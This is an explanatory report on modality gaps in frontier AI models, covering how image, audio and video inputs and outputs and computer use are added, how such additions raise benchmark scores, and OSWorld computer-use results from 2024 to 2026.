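# Modality gaps in frontier AI systems: missing inputs, outputs and computer use, and what closing them shows about general capability

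## What a modality gap is, and three ways that closing it can raise a score

In artificial intelligence, a modality is a type of input a model accepts or output it produces, such as text, images, audio, video or robot movement. Early large language models worked only with text. Current models differ in which other inputs they accept, which outputs they produce and whether they can operate a computer. A modality gap is an input type, output type or tool ability that a model lacks. For example, a model that accepts photographs but not sound has a gap in audio input, and one that accepts speech but replies only in writing has a gap in audio output.

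Developers have closed many of these gaps, and test scores tend to rise when they do. The rise is hard to interpret because it can have different causes. The model may have improved in general capability, meaning ability across many kinds of task (researchers disagree about how to define and measure it). Or it may already have had the relevant skill and lacked only a way to receive the question.

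A model that handles more modalities is not necessarily more capable. Gemma 4 is a family of Google DeepMind models that anyone can download. According to the model card, the smallest model, with 2.3 billion effective parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), takes text, images and audio as inputs. The largest, with about 31 billion, takes text and images but not audio. On MMLU Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, the smallest scores 60.0% and the largest 85.2%.

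The phrase "modality gap" has other meanings in research. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) and *TokenSwap* (2026) both use it for the drop in a model's score when the same content arrives in another format, such as an image instead of text. "Format gap" is a clearer name for that drop, because the model accepts both formats but does worse with one of them. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses "modality gap" for the separation between image vectors and text vectors inside models such as CLIP, which matches pictures to captions. That geometric gap is not the subject here.

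### How a language model takes in an image or a sound

A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the sequence of vectors through dozens of layers before it predicts the next token. The vectors don't have to come from text. To give the model a picture, engineers need to turn it into vectors of the right length and put them into the sequence.

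Most developers use a separate encoder to add image or speech input to a language model. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe. Developers train an encoder on images or speech and, separately, a language model on text. They join the two with a connector, often a single matrix, which converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. Then they train the combined model a little further.

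The encoder can be much smaller than the rest of the model. In the largest Gemma 4 model, the vision encoder has 550 million parameters, less than 2% of the total, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). It divides the image into small patches and passes the model at most 1,120 vectors for it. Users can lower that limit to as few as 70, which is faster but loses detail. Google DeepMind recommends low settings for captions and video and high settings for small print. A model's score on photographed documents therefore depends partly on a setting unrelated to its reasoning. Gemma 4 models have no separate video encoder and process video as a series of still frames. The largest model doesn't accept audio, so it can't use a video's sound.

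Gemma 4 12B, a mid-sized member of the family, has no encoders. It takes image patches of 48 by 48 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch is a list of 6,912 numbers. One matrix multiplication turns that list into a vector of 3,840 numbers, the same length as a text token's vector, and the model adds a marker for the patch's position in the picture. It handles sound more simply, cutting the raw recording into 40-millisecond chunks of 640 numbers each and projecting each chunk directly into the same space. Google left out separate encoders because they add delay and use more memory, according to *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. To demonstrate video input, Google gave the model one frame per second of a conference talk, together with the soundtrack.

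Harwath and colleagues found that the early layers of such a model mostly process text, images and sound separately. They gave Gemma 4 12B the same speech recordings alongside different texts and pictures, and compared the vectors for the speech at every layer. In the first 12 of 48 layers, the accompanying text or picture hardly affected these vectors. In a second test, the researchers ran text, images and sound through the early layers in isolation and only then merged them. The model normally gets 40.4% right on questions that require both a picture and a sound clip. It kept about that accuracy when the inputs were merged by layer 12, but fell to the 25% expected from random guessing when they were merged much later. Training had in effect produced an encoder inside the model. A compact, audio-only copy of those 12 layers, about 7% of their size, kept most of their performance on speech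 tests.

A new input could raise a model's score without changing its reasoning. In the standard design, the language model has learned to reason from text before anyone attaches an encoder. Even in an encoder-free model, the part that takes in sound or pictures stays fairly distinct from the part that works on the question. A model can also accept an input but handle it poorly. Harwath and colleagues cite a speech transcription benchmark on which Gemma 4 12B has a word error rate of 23.9%, against 11.1% for a much smaller model in the same family that kept its audio encoder.

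### Native abilities, tools and the harness

An ability is native when the model performs it without calling another model or program. A text-only model can instead use a tool, such as a captioning program that takes a photograph and returns a paragraph about it. The combined system can then handle images, but the model still has the gap and doesn't receive any detail the caption leaves out.

Developers draw this line in different places in their documents. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) has a table with separate rows for input modalities, output modalities and tool use. Every model in it accepts text, images, video and audio, but their outputs differ. Gemini 2.0 Flash could also produce images as well as text, and the 2.5 models could produce audio as well as text, though these features were experimental or in preview. The earlier Gemini 1.5 could transcribe and summarise speech but answered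 only in text; Google trained the 2.5 models to generate speech themselves. The report also refers to "native tool use". For web search, the native part is deciding when to search and what to search for, which Google trained the models to do, while a separate search engine does the searching.

OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists image input as a feature of the model, and image generation and computer use as tools. For image generation, the model writes a request and the tool makes the picture. In computer use, the model operates ordinary software by viewing the screen and issuing clicks, scrolls and keystrokes. The tool only passes on screenshots and carries out actions, while the model has to read the screen and choose what to do. Although listed as a tool, computer use therefore depends on the model's native image input.

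An ability can also move from the surrounding software into the model. Uberti and Malkani explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that earlier voice systems used a tiny separate model to guess when the speaker had finished, and the large model could start only after that guess. The voice model in OpenAI's GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time and does not use a separate detector.

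The software around a model is called its harness, or scaffold. It supplies the inputs, tools and memory, and runs the loop in which the model acts and sees the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of an agent measures the harness and the model together. A better score may therefore come from a better harness around an unchanged model, and a harness can also hold a model back. Harnesses contain assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* observes that these assumptions become outdated. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work early as it neared the limit on how much text it could hold at once, so Anthropic's engineers built resets into the harness. Anyone comparing models from different years has to decide whether to give each one the old harness or one that suits it.

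### Three gains inside one score

A hypothetical test has 100 tasks, of which 80 are in text and 20 need an image. A text-only model solves 60, all of them text tasks. Its developer adds image input, and the new version solves 74.

| Tasks | Number | Successes before | Successes after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 80 | 60 | 64 |
| Image | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 74 |

Eight of the fourteen new successes are image tasks that the old version could already solve from a written description. One such task might show a photo of a receipt and ask what discount the customer received. The old version could do the arithmetic but could not take the photo as input. This is an access gain, meaning that the score rises because the model can now apply a skill it already had.

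Two of the new successes need visual skill, such as judging whether two drawings show the same object from different angles. An ordinary description of the drawings doesn't give enough information to tell. This is a specific gain, because the model has learned something new that is useful only for images.

The remaining four are text-only tasks that the old version failed. If training on pictures taught the model something about how objects fit together in space, and this now helps it with a written puzzle about packing boxes, the improvement is a transfer gain, meaning that adding the modality raised performance on other tasks.

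The transfer gain bears most directly on general capability, because it appears on tasks that don't involve the new modality. An access gain can make a model far more useful, but it also means that the old score understated what the model could do. The specific gain adds an ability, and whether that makes a model more generally capable depends on the definition of general capability.

The total doesn't show how much each kind of gain contributed. Someone who sees only 60 and then 74 knows that the three gains add up to fourteen, but there are 120 ways to divide fourteen successes among them, and all fourteen could come from access or from transfer. The size of the jump also depends on the mix of tasks. With 50 text tasks and 50 image tasks, and the same success rates within each type, the same change to the model would have raised the total from about 38 to 65. A composite index, which combines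 scores from several benchmarks into one number, has both problems.

Scoring text and image tasks separately helps a good deal. It shows that four of the new successes are on text tasks, which leaves ten to divide between access and specific gains. But image input may not explain the four text successes, because a new version of a model usually also comes with newer data and more training, and either could account for them. Four is also a net figure, so the model may have gained six text tasks and lost two.

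### Studies that can tell the gains apart

To isolate an access gain, researchers can give a model the same question in more than one format. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, took written problems, rendered each as an image of black text on white, and tested models on the original text, on the image, and on the model's own transcription of the image. The difference between the first two scores then splits exactly:

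text − image = (text − transcription) + (transcription − image)

The first bracket is what the model loses by misreading the picture, and the second is what it loses by reasoning from the picture instead of from its own transcription. Lau and colleagues call this second part the reasoning-access gap, and it can be the larger one. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, solved 76.4% of a set of maths problems from its own transcriptions and 70.9% from the images. A model may therefore be able to apply only some of its skills to images. Suppose the text-only model in the example could have solved eleven of the image tasks from descriptions, and the new version solves eight of those from the images. The new version has the skills to solve the other three but still cannot apply them to pictures.

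Rendered text allows a clean comparison because the two versions contain the same words. Photographs and diagrams are harder because someone has to describe them. The access gain looks too large if the writer does part of the task, for example by mentioning that two triangles are similar, and too small if the writer leaves something out.

Finding a specific gain takes two steps. First, researchers test the same trained model with image input off and then on. The model has whatever it learned from pictures in both runs, so the difference between the scores excludes transfer. In the example, the new version scores 64 with images off and 74 with images on, a difference of ten. Second, researchers subtract the eight tasks that a written description was enough to solve, which leaves two.

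To test for transfer, researchers need to train two similar models, only one of them with images, and test both on text. If the model trained without images also solves 64 text tasks, the four extra successes did not come from images. Training on images takes computing power, so researchers can give both models the same amount of text or the same total computation, but not both. With equal text, the model with images gets more training overall, and with equal computation it gets less text, which may hide a real gain from transfer.

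## What frontier models accept and produce, and how each gap was closed

Developers rarely publish matched training runs of that kind for their largest models, but they do list what each model accepts and produces. These lists and the models' release dates show which gaps remain and how others closed.

### The leading models in December 2026

The general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept text and images, but they differ in their support for audio and video. OpenAI lists images as "Input only" for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship until November, and marks audio and video "Not supported". Anthropic's *Models overview*, from October, lists text and image input and text output for every current Claude model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists the same for that model, which was released on 1 September.

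Google's models accept more types of input. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video files as inputs and text as the only output. Google DeepMind's September card for a successor, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), lists the same inputs and output.

All three companies have since released newer flagships. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). The opening summary of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* mentions better professional outputs, coding, computer use and efficiency, but no new type of input or output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that reads detailed images and PDFs, but does not mention listening or speaking. Google made Gemini 4 Carbon available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Google Cloud's *Google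 models* lists fields Carbon works in, such as coding, finance and law, but not its inputs. Anthropic reports Carbon's score on a test of reading charts without tools, so Carbon does accept images.

In the table, "native" means the model handles the modality itself, "tool" means it calls another model, and "code" means it writes a program that draws or plays the result. "No" means the developer does not list the modality. A question mark means the answer is unclear from the documents named here. Computer use always involves outside software, so the last column records only whether the model can do it.

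| Model | Image in | Audio in | Video in | Image out | Audio out | Video out | Computer use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Native | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Native | No | No | Tool | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Native | ? | ? | Code | Code | Code | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Native | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Native | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Yes |
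| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Native | Native | Native | No | No | No | ? |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Native | Native | Native | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | Native | No | As frames | No | No | No | ? |
| Gemma 4 12B (open-weight) | Native | Native | As frames | No | No | No | ? |

The new flagships probably accept every type of input that their predecessors did. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon accepts images, audio and video, as Google's main models have since at least Gemini 2.5.

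The "code" entries for Claude Fable 5.2 come from Anthropic's description of it making animations and "educational videos with sound in code". The model writes a program, and running the program produces the video. Any model that programs well can do some of this, so the row differs from Claude Fable 5.1's mainly because of what Anthropic advertises. The method suits diagrams and moving charts, but it works poorly for a realistic film of a dog on a beach, because fur is hard to describe in code.

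"Video in" also means different things for different models. NVIDIA, which hosts Gemma 4 31B, limits video to 60 seconds at one frame per second, so the model receives a full minute as sixty still images. These take up 4,200 vectors at the lowest image setting and 67,200 at the highest. The model misses anything that begins and ends between two frames. A developer could send the same sixty stills to GPT-6 Astra as ordinary images, so the difference between "No" for GPT-6 Astra and "As frames" for Gemma 4 31B is partly one of labelling.

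### Google's specialised models

No general-purpose model in the table lists audio or video as a direct output. Google provides these outputs through separate models, many of which it builds from a general one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists text as the only output of Gemini 3 Pro, Google's most advanced model for complex tasks in late 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) describes a version that produces images. For speech, Google DeepMind (2026) built Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* (2026) describes a live translator with the same base.

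Gemini Omni Flash generates video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) presents it as a step towards models that turn any input into any output, "starting with video". Models for robots follow two designs. One directly controls a robot's movements, as described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025), and the other plans in text, as described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026).

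| Model | Card published | Built on | Accepts | Produces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device | June 2025 | Gemma | Text, images, readings of the robot's own position | Robot actions, as numbers |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Text, images | Images |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Text, images, audio, video | Audio, text |
| Gemini Omni Flash | May 2026 | Not stated | Text, images, audio, video | Video with sound |
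| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | Audio | Audio, text |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | July 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Text, images, audio, video | Text |

Google as a company has closed nearly every gap, but its general-purpose models still have three output gaps, so it matters whether a claim of progress refers to the company or to those models. For example, Gemini 3 Pro still could not generate images after Google released Gemini 3 Pro Image.

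### Conflicts between documents, and what a list of inputs leaves out

Google's documents are inconsistent about Gemini Omni Flash. The model card lists audio as an input, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview*, which describes the version that developers could use from 30 June 2026, marks audio "Not supported". The documents also differ on outputs, since Google Cloud lists text as well as video.

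The most likely explanation is that the card describes the model, while Google Cloud describes one service built on it, which may not offer everything the model can do. When the card came out in May, people could use the model only through Google's own products, such as the Gemini app and YouTube, and Google had not yet opened it to developers. Google Cloud also limits video "with audio" to ten seconds. If that limit applies to uploads, the preview may accept a soundtrack inside a video but reject a separate sound file. If this explanation is right, the model accepts audio input, but developers using the preview had access to at most part of that capability.

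The Gemma 4 family has a similar conflict. Google Cloud lists audio input only for the two smallest models, but the encoder-free Gemma 4 12B also accepts raw audio. Google introduced the 12B model separately from the rest of the family and probably never updated Google Cloud's one-line description to include it.

Even an accurate list of inputs and outputs doesn't show how well a model handles them. A model can accept sound and still handle it badly, as Gemma 4 12B's transcription errors showed. Google DeepMind published the model card for Gemini Omni Flash without any test results, promising them for the later release to developers, though the card lists complex motion and accurate lettering as weaknesses. Safety testing can also be uneven across input types. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google DeepMind reports automated safety results for text and image inputs, but the table has no row for audio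 or video, which the model also accepts.

A model that accepts audio may still be unable to hold a spoken conversation, which requires it to follow speech as it arrives, notice interruptions and reply within a fraction of a second. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts audio files, but its June 2025 entry in Google's *Gemini models* lists the Live API, Google's service for real-time conversation, as "Not supported". A later edition lists the Live API the same way for Gemini 3 Pro.

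### Releases from 2023 to 2026

The table below lists the main releases that closed a gap. Only three of its seven Google dates, those for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, Gemini 3 Pro Image and Gemini Robotics ER 2, match Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. That list shows when Google published or last updated each card, so it isn't a reliable record of release dates. For example, the Gemini Omni Flash card is listed under 27 August, though it was first published in May 2026.

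| Date | Release | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Image input, for one partner only |
| September 2023 | ChatGPT update (OpenAI) | Image input for paying users, and speech through separate models |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Native speech, in demonstrations |
| September 2024 | Advanced Voice Mode (OpenAI) | GPT-4o's native speech for most paying users |
| October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Computer use, as a public test version |
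| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Image and speech output, for early testers |
| January 2025 | Operator (OpenAI) | Computer use inside a web browser |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o image generation (OpenAI) | Native image output |
| March 2025 | Gemini Robotics (Google) | Robot movement |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (Google) | Computer use, in a specialised model |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Image (Google) | Image output built on a flagship |
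| May 2026 | Gemini Omni Flash (Google) | Video output with sound |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash update (Google) | Computer use in a general-purpose model |
| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics ER 2 (Google) | Planning for robots, built on Gemini 3.5 Flash |

A model can have an ability long before the public can use it. OpenAI finished training the image-reading version of GPT-4 in 2022. In March 2023 it showed the feature to the public but gave it only to Be My Eyes, whose app describes surroundings to blind people. Paying ChatGPT users got it in September 2023. Anyone who judged GPT-4 by its public features would have seen a jump in ability that month, although the change was mostly in who had access.

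GPT-4o followed the same pattern. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated spoken conversation and showed images that GPT-4o had generated. Users could at first send only text and images, and OpenAI did not release image generation until March 2025.

Computer use developed differently, because it combined abilities that models already had. Claude could read images and call tools before October 2024. Anthropic trained it further to work out where to click on a screenshot, which required counting pixels accurately. The training used only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and Anthropic reported that the skill quickly carried over to other software. This is some evidence of transfer between programs, but it comes from the developer's own account, which included no comparison model.

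OpenAI's Operator ran on a version of GPT-4o given extra training to use a browser. Six months later, OpenAI folded Operator into a broader ChatGPT agent. By the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI was advertising computer use as a leading strength of its general-purpose flagship. It updated the harness around the model on the same day, and attributed a 1.9-fold speedup on one set of web tasks to the model and harness together.

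### Adding an encoder or calling a second model

Developers have used several methods to close these gaps, and each changes the model to a different degree.

Adding an encoder to an existing language model is the standard way to close an input gap. For example, Google Cloud describes PaliGemma, an open Google model, as a combination of Gemma, which at the time handled only text, and SigLIP, a separately trained image encoder. Adding an encoder does not enable the language model to produce images.

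Calling a second model closes gaps in both inputs and outputs without changing the language model. In ChatGPT's first voice feature, one model transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. According to OpenAI, the average delay was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The transcript kept only the words, so the language model could not tell a joke from a complaint by the tone of voice, or notice a second speaker.

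GPT-6 Astra makes pictures in a similar way. OpenAI lists image generation as one of the model's ten tools, alongside web search and a program for running code. The language model only has to call the tool when a picture would help and describe the picture it should make.

### Merging a specialised model, or training on several outputs at once

A developer can also train a specialised model first and move its ability into the main model later. OpenAI and Google both did this for computer use. The developer can include the specialist's training tasks in the main model's next training run, or train the main model to imitate a large collection of the specialist's recorded sessions, which is called distillation.

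Computer use is well suited to merging into a general-purpose model because it needs no new type of output. To press a button, a model writes a short text command giving the action and position, such as a click at 412 pixels across and 230 down. The only other requirement is image input, which the leading models already had. Image and speech output need extra machinery to turn the model's results into pixels or sound. This difference probably helps explain why computer use has moved into general-purpose models while image and speech generation have largely stayed in separate ones.

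A model can control a robot's movements directly or through other programs. Gemini Robotics On-Device receives camera images, an instruction and a list of numbers for the robot's own position, and returns actions as another list of numbers. It repeats this as the robot moves. Gemini Robotics ER 2 produces only text. It watches the scene, plans the steps, calls other programs to carry them out and checks whether they succeeded, much as a model using a computer does.

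A model that outputs only text can do a lot in robotics. On a simulated robotics test that Anthropic ran internally, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic announced no new input or output for the newer model, so the score more than doubled without any sign that a modality gap had closed. The improvement could come from better planning, better code or practice on similar tasks.

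The most thorough method is to train one model on several types of output together. In one common version, developers convert pictures and sound into tokens as well, so that a training example might contain forty text tokens, then a thousand image tokens, then more text. The model learns to predict each token from all the earlier ones, whatever their type. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce

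loss = − Σ w(t) · log p(x(t) | x(1), …, x(t−1))

where x(t) is the token at position t, p is the probability that the model gave to it, and w(t) is a weight that the developers choose. The weights matter because a picture has so many more tokens than its caption. Without them, a model trained on captioned pictures would spend most of its effort on predicting small patches of colour.

OpenAI said that it trained GPT-4o as a single network across text, images and audio. The model could respond to speech in about 0.3 seconds on average, and it received the tone of voice as well as the words. Joint training has the clearest chance of any method that training on one modality will improve another, because the same parameters serve them all. Sharing parameters also makes it the riskiest method, since training for pictures can use up capacity or computing time that would otherwise improve the model's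 text.

### How a model makes a picture itself

Imagen 4 is a typical separate image generator. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) describes it as a latent diffusion model. In such a system, one network first compresses each training picture into a smaller grid of numbers, z. The developers then mix random noise into the grid:

z(t) = a(t) · z + b(t) · noise

At early steps the picture's share, a(t), is large, and by the last step almost nothing but noise remains. A second network is trained to predict the noise from the noisy grid, the step number and the text prompt. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, usually over a few dozen steps. It then expands the finished grid back into pixels. The prompt influences every step, but the generator receives nothing from a conversation except the prompt and any image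 that comes with it.

When a chat model calls a generator like this, the generator receives only what the chat model puts in the request. A user might upload a photo of a kitchen and ask for green cupboards with everything else left alone. If the chat model passes on only a written description, the generator draws a different kitchen with green cupboards. Passing on the photo helps, and Imagen 4 accepts image files. But if the user said ten messages earlier that the window must stay visible, the generator can follow that instruction only if the chat model includes it in the request.

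With native image generation, the network that reads the conversation also produces the picture. One way to do this uses the image tokens described above. A separate network, trained beforehand, divides a picture into a grid of perhaps 32 by 32 cells and replaces each cell with the closest entry in a fixed list of a few thousand visual patterns, so the picture becomes 1,024 tokens. To generate a picture, the language model writes these tokens one after another, as it would write words, and a decoder turns them into pixels. Each image token can depend directly on the uploaded photo, the remark about the window and the part of the picture already drawn.

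OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, meaning the model produces a picture piece by piece, and contrasted it with the diffusion method of its older generator, DALL·E. Google DeepMind gives less detail about Gemini 3 Pro Image. Its model card refers readers to Gemini 3 Pro for the architecture and gives the image output limit as 64,000 tokens. The model accepts up to a million tokens of context, and Google Cloud allows up to 14 reference images, which helps keep a character's face the same from one picture to the next.

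Developers can also combine native generation with diffusion by having a language model produce vectors that guide a diffusion network, and they can train the two together. The generation is still native because the image is based on the model's internal processing of the conversation instead of on a written summary.

Developers can replace a separate generator without retraining the language model, and they pay for it only when someone wants a picture. A chat model with image input can also check the result and request corrections. The generator behind a tool may itself be a native image model, which makes the distinction between native and tool-based generation even less clear. In April 2025, OpenAI began offering developers the image model behind GPT-4o's pictures as a separate product, which its later language models could call as a tool.

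### Gaps that reopened

OpenAI's flagship models have not steadily gained inputs and outputs. GPT-4o handled speech natively in 2024, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, took text and images and returned text. GPT-6 Astra has the same inputs and outputs as GPT-5. OpenAI still develops voice models, such as the one in GPT-Live, but offers them separately.

Google's main models have kept all of their input types, but their range of outputs has narrowed. Google listed the same four input types for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash could generate images, but Google marks image and audio generation "Not supported" for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

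Among Google's open models, Gemma 3n accepted text, images, video and audio, according to Google Cloud. It was designed for devices with little computing power. The larger Gemma 3 models accepted only text and images, and the largest Gemma 4 model still can't accept audio.

These cases weaken any simple link between the number of modalities a model handles and its general capability. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most capable model, although it accepts fewer types of input than GPT-4o did more than two years earlier. The company evidently made its models much better at mathematics, programming and computer use without supporting audio in the flagship. "Not supported" describes what customers can send to the model, not necessarily what it was trained on. Audio training may still be useful, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-6 Astra learned from recordings or transcripts.

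### Why developers leave a modality out

Developers have most often given safety as the reason for holding back an ability. Google DeepMind says that Gemini Omni Flash can change what people say in an existing video, but that the company is restricting this ability while it works out how to offer it "safely and responsibly". A user could, for example, make a politician appear to say something they never said.

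OpenAI gave similar reasons in 2023 and 2024. Before it released GPT-4's image input, it tested for risks such as the model identifying strangers from photographs, and trained the model to refuse such requests. When it announced GPT-4o, it said that audio brought new risks and that it needed time for safety work, further training and technical infrastructure. It limited the model to a few preset voices so that users could not make it imitate a particular person. In June 2024 it postponed the voice feature again to improve the model's refusals and to prepare for millions of users.

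In these cases, the developer had a model with the ability but chose not to offer it to users. Closing the gap depended more on the developer allowing its use and doing some extra safety training than on teaching the model a new skill.

The companies' model pages don't explain why gaps persist in their flagship models. OpenAI marks audio "Not supported" for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic just lists what Claude accepts. Cost and speed are plausible explanations. A model that works on a problem for several minutes is too slow for conversation, and a voice product needs a fast model more than it needs the strongest one. Google's specifications fit this explanation. Google DeepMind built Gemini 3.1 Flash Live on Gemini 3 Pro but gave it a context window of 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of Gemini 3 Pro's million. That is usually enough for a spoken conversation, while someone who wants the model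 to read a large collection of code needs the longer window and has little use for voice.

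## Benchmarks of computer use from 2024 to 2026

Computer use is the easiest of these gaps to follow over time, because researchers have tested it with one family of benchmarks since April 2024. The best score on the original tasks has risen from about 12% to more than 85%, and the benchmark's developers have since written much harder tasks. But a model can raise its score by reading the screen better, by planning better or by writing a script that avoids most of the clicking.

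### The action loop

A model operates a computer in a loop. The harness sends it a screenshot, the user's instruction and a record of earlier steps. The model returns a short command, and the harness carries it out and takes a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a step limit.

One office task from OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of computer use, starts with a spreadsheet open in LibreOffice Calc, a free program similar to Excel. The model has to fill each blank cell in columns B to E with the value from the cell above. Suppose that B2 contains the word "North" and that B3 and B4 are blank. A model might proceed as follows:

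1. It finds B2 in the first screenshot and clicks on it, at 212 pixels across and 305 down.
2. The new screenshot shows a border around B2. The model holds Shift and clicks on B4, which selects all three cells.
3. It presses Ctrl+D, the shortcut for copying the top cell downwards.
4. The next screenshot shows "North" in all three cells, so the model moves on to the next blank and scrolls down when it needs to.
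5. With no blanks left, it presses Ctrl+S to save. A window opens with a question about the file format, and the model has to notice it in the next screenshot and click on an answer.

A small error can spoil the result. If the first click lands one row too high, on B1, the shortcut copies the column heading over "North" and both blanks. The model can correct this only if it checks the next screenshot.

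The model misses whatever happens between screenshots, just as it does between frames when video is sent as stills. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) gives the example of a moving pop-up on a hotel booking page, which a person can close without effort. The model correctly locates the close button in the screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the click arrives.

### OSWorld and the rise from 15% to 85%

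XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the OSWorld benchmark in April 2024. It has 369 tasks, or 361 without the eight that need Google Drive. Each task runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with ordinary programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reviewed the tasks in 2025 and found most of them short and realistic. The median task takes six actions, and only 5% take more than 50. About 8% are impossible by design, and a model passes these by marking them as impossible.

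A script marks each task as a pass or a fail by checking only the final state of the machine, so the model may use any method. In the spreadsheet task, the script could compare the saved file with a correct copy. College students who tested the benchmark passed about 72% of the tasks, with a median time of two minutes per task. Some of their failures probably came from unclear instructions, unfamiliar software and broken tasks, so an expert might do considerably better.

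The first score in the table below, for the best model when the benchmark launched, comes from XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*. The October 2024 score comes from LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*, and the February and May 2026 scores come from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*. Both sites collect published results. The June figures come from R&D World (2026), which took them from Anthropic's system cards and OpenAI's launch materials. The last figure comes from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies the results that the OSWorld team has verified. The 2026 dates are those of the listings, and some of the models came out earlier.

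| Date | Model | Score | Version of the tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | Best model at launch | 12.2% | Original |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | Original |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | Verified |
| May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | Verified |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Verified |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | Verified |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Verified |
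| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | Verified |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 85.4% | Verified |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, official listing | 86.0% | Verified |

"Verified" refers to a repaired set of tasks that XLANG Lab announced in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). According to Epoch AI, the repair changed most of the instructions and checking scripts, and the lab has since edited another 10% or so of the instructions. Clearer instructions and fairer checks can raise a score without any change in the model.

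Test conditions changed too. LLM Stats' *OSWorld Extended* lists 22.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the model was allowed more steps, so the starting point could be 15% or 22%. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic fixed the harness's zoom tool and allowed up to 128,000 tokens per turn. Steel.dev, whose leaderboard notes the conditions behind each score, warns against comparing the Opus 4.8 score directly with older ones.

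Repairs and generous settings can't explain most of the rise, though. People passed 72% of the original tasks, so at most 28% were impossible, but the best score rose by about 70 points. When the best score was almost 70%, Epoch AI also concluded that much of the progress reflected better computer use.

By mid-2026, scores on the benchmark had little room to rise. The highest score on the official leaderboard, 90.2%, belongs to Intelligence-Indeed Agent. Epoch AI had found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. Some errors make a task easier to pass, such as a script that accepts any reduction in a spreadsheet's zoom level, while others make it impossible to pass. At scores this high, a two-point difference between models may reflect faulty tasks more than skill.

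### Longer tasks, and two ways to score them

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 because high scores on two-minute tasks were weak evidence of performance on longer work. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task.

In one task, the model has to submit an expense claim. It reads a guide to the claims website, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and gets the employee's details from an earlier claim. A new email may change the claim while the model is working. If the evidence is inconsistent, the model should ask the user, who is simulated by another language model. The lab built its own copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat, to keep the tasks stable. Epoch AI had criticised the original benchmark because about 10% of its tasks relied on live websites.

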